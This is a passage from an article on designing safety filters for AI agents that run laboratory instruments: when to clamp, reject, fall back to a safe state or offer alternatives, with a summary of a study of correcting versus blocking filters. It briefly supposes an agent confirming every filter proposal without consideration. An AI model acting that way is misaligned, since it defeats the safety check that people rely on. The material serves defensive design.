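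If the filter rejects the command, the flow stays at 2 L/min. If the agent then takes a minute to read the error and send a new command, the mixture warms by 18 °C, and probably more, because the reaction speeds up as it warms. If the filter clamps the command, the flow rises to 10 L/min, and the net 200 W of cooling lowers the mixture's temperature by 6 °C a minute. Getting 10 L/min instead of the requested 12 hardly matters compared with staying at 2.

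This argument holds only if every value between the current setting and the limit is safer than the current one. That is usually true when lowering the power of a laser or heater. It isn't always true of cooling, as the Huddersfield explosion showed, because reagent can build up in a cold mixture if the feed is running or restarts. Someone who knows the process therefore has to decide in advance which settings have a safe direction, and the response to overheating should stop the feed as well as increase the cooling.

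A better design gives the agent emergency commands that contain no numbers, such as "stop the feed and cool at the maximum rate", so no value can be out of range. The Lab Agent Protocol's emergency stop contains no numbers, and Zhu and colleagues also prevent instruments from refusing it for lack of permission. An agent's credentials may cover only certain operations, but the instrument must obey a stop from any agent with valid credentials for that instrument, even if those credentials don't include stopping.

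For Dalesio's second case, bad input, neither clamping nor holding the old value is reliable. If a thermometer has failed, a controller may calculate a heater power that is within range but wrong. Some laboratory software goes to a prepared safe state instead. UW-Madison Chem Shops' *limits* describes auto-rxn, a program for unattended chemical reactions. If a setpoint or a measurement goes outside its limits, or the two differ by more than a set tolerance, the program moves each device to its fallback position and stops the reaction. A heater might turn off, while a stirrer might keep its current setting. Fallbacks can change between recipe steps, because the safest position may be different once a reagent is in the vessel.

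Under auto-rxn's rule, a single setpoint of 95 °C where the limit is 80 °C would end the whole reaction. That is a sound response to a failed sensor, but it is wasteful when the agent has only requested a wrong value. Checking the agent's request before it reaches such a program would reserve that response for real faults.

### A study of filters that correct an agent

The emergency example illustrates a more general argument against refusal. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, presented at a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI, Pandya, Bland and colleagues argue that filters for AI agents should do more than block actions, because doing nothing can be dangerous. They tested this mainly in a driving simulation, where a language model used a written description of the scene to steer a car past obstacles at constant speed and could turn left, turn right or go straight.

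The researchers trained a small language model as a filter that predicted whether the agent's next action would make a crash unavoidable and, if so, substituted its own. They compared this with a filter that could only detect danger and stop. Each filter protected three different agents.

The correcting filter gave the highest success rate with all three agents, where success meant reaching the goal safely. The filter that only blocked had the lowest failure rate, but only because each block ended the simulation before the car could crash. Its success rate was no higher than with no filter.

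Adding a correction to the blocking filter didn't help much because the filter checked only whether the next action would cause a crash, and by the time it intervened, it was often too late to steer away. A filter that corrects actions therefore has to predict far enough ahead for the correction to work, whereas clamping a setpoint requires no such prediction.

In a second test, the agent had to get a shopping cart under a $50 budget before checkout by removing a limited number of items. The trained model succeeded with seven of eight carts. Three untrained models from the same family managed four or five, and the larger GPT-4o also managed seven. This test had no filter that only blocked, so it doesn't compare blocking with correcting.

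The driving result applies best to laboratory equipment that can't safely wait for another command, since the simulated car was moving at 10 metres a second. The simulation is therefore a much better model of a robot arm in motion, or of a reaction that is already giving off heat, than of a reactor at 25 °C with no reagent in it. That reactor can safely wait all night, and blocking a command doesn't end the experiment because the agent can send another.

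Success also means something different in an experiment. Any safe route to the goal counted as a success for the car, so a detour mattered little. If a filter changes the temperature of an experiment, the reactor may run safely but no longer test what the experiment was meant to test. Pandya and colleagues didn't need to measure that kind of failure.

The filter that Pandya and colleagues tested did not clamp either. Turning left has no nearest permitted value, so the filter replaced it with an action it had learned from many simulated outcomes. Pandya and colleagues note that the method needs a simulator that gives reliable safety results. A laboratory studying a new reaction is unlikely to have one. Even with such a simulator, the trained model failed in 18.8% of runs when it drove the car by itself. The study is good evidence that a filter should sometimes act instead of refusing, but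 it gives little support for changing an experiment's setpoint to the nearest limit.

### Refusing and offering an alternative

A filter can also refuse the command and offer a permitted one, which it carries out only if the agent agrees. The Lab Agent Protocol already has most of what this needs in its method for proposing exact settings from a goal stated in ordinary language. Each proposal has an identifier, which the agent sends back with a signed confirmation to accept, without retyping any numbers. The instrument's program checks the limits again and then runs exactly the proposed settings.

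When a goal leaves out details, the program returns questions about them. For "scan this sample", these cover the start angle, the end angle and the step size, with a choice of 0.01° or 0.05° for the step.

Zhu and colleagues don't use this method for out-of-range commands, which produce only an error with the parameter and its limit. But a laboratory could add a proposal to that error and still follow the protocol's rule, because the original task would never run.

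In the two-pump reactor, the filter would reject the request for 4 mL/min of A and 8 of B, leave both pumps at their old rates, and return the three permitted pairs compared earlier: 4 mL/min of A with 5 of B, 2.5 with 5, or 5 with 5. The agent could then choose the pair that suits its purpose, or use none of them and change the experiment.

Having the filter propose a value takes one more exchange of messages, so it is unsuitable for emergencies and for controllers that send a value every second. A proposal can also go out of date. If a rate limit applies and the reactor has cooled since the filter made the proposal, the step may now be too large, which is why the second check matters.

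The bigger weakness is that an agent may confirm every proposal without considering it, which amounts to reported clamping with an extra step. A laboratory could test for this by giving the agent a task in which the ratio of B to A must stay at 2.0, then putting a proposal of 4 mL/min for A and 5 mL/min for B, a ratio of only 1.25, at the top of the list.

For unattended runs, the agent could agree to clamping in advance by including a tolerance in the request, such as "81 °C, or anything down to 79 °C". With a ceiling of 80 °C, the filter would apply 80 °C and report it, and the overnight campaign would continue. The filter would still reject a request for 95 °C with the same 2 °C tolerance. The agent decides how much change the experiment can tolerate, so the filter only has to compare two numbers.

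### A response for each type of command

The table assumes that the filter reports every change and refusal and logs both the requested and the applied value. If a command fits more than one row, the emergency row takes priority, followed by the row for exact approval by a person.

| Type of command | Response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | Always obey | It has no value to check, and a delay can cause harm |
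| Emergency change in a direction known to be safer, such as more coolant with the feed stopped | Clamp at once | Refusal would leave the dangerous setting in force |
| Command based on a failed or implausible sensor reading | Go to a prepared safe state | Neither the new value nor the old one is reliable |
| Exact command that a person has approved | Reject | Nobody has approved the changed value |
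| Output of a feedback controller, such as heater power | Clamp, and give the controller the applied value | The controller still aims for the same setpoint, and the applied value prevents windup |
| Permitted setpoint that would change too fast | Limit the rate and keep the destination | The instrument still reaches the requested value |
| Request over the limit by less than half the instrument's smallest step | Clamp | The difference is too small for the instrument to apply |
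| Request that comes with a tolerance | Clamp within the tolerance, otherwise reject | The agent has already accepted the change |
| Harmless setting that the agent can easily correct, such as a camera's exposure for a test image | Clamp | A poor result costs little, and the agent can repeat it |
| Single setpoint chosen for an experiment | Reject and offer a permitted value | The nearest value may not serve the experiment's purpose |
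| Several settings chosen to work together | Reject the whole group and offer permitted combinations | Changing one setting can make the others unsuitable |
| Missing value, wrong device or wrong type of data | Reject | There is no nearest permitted value |
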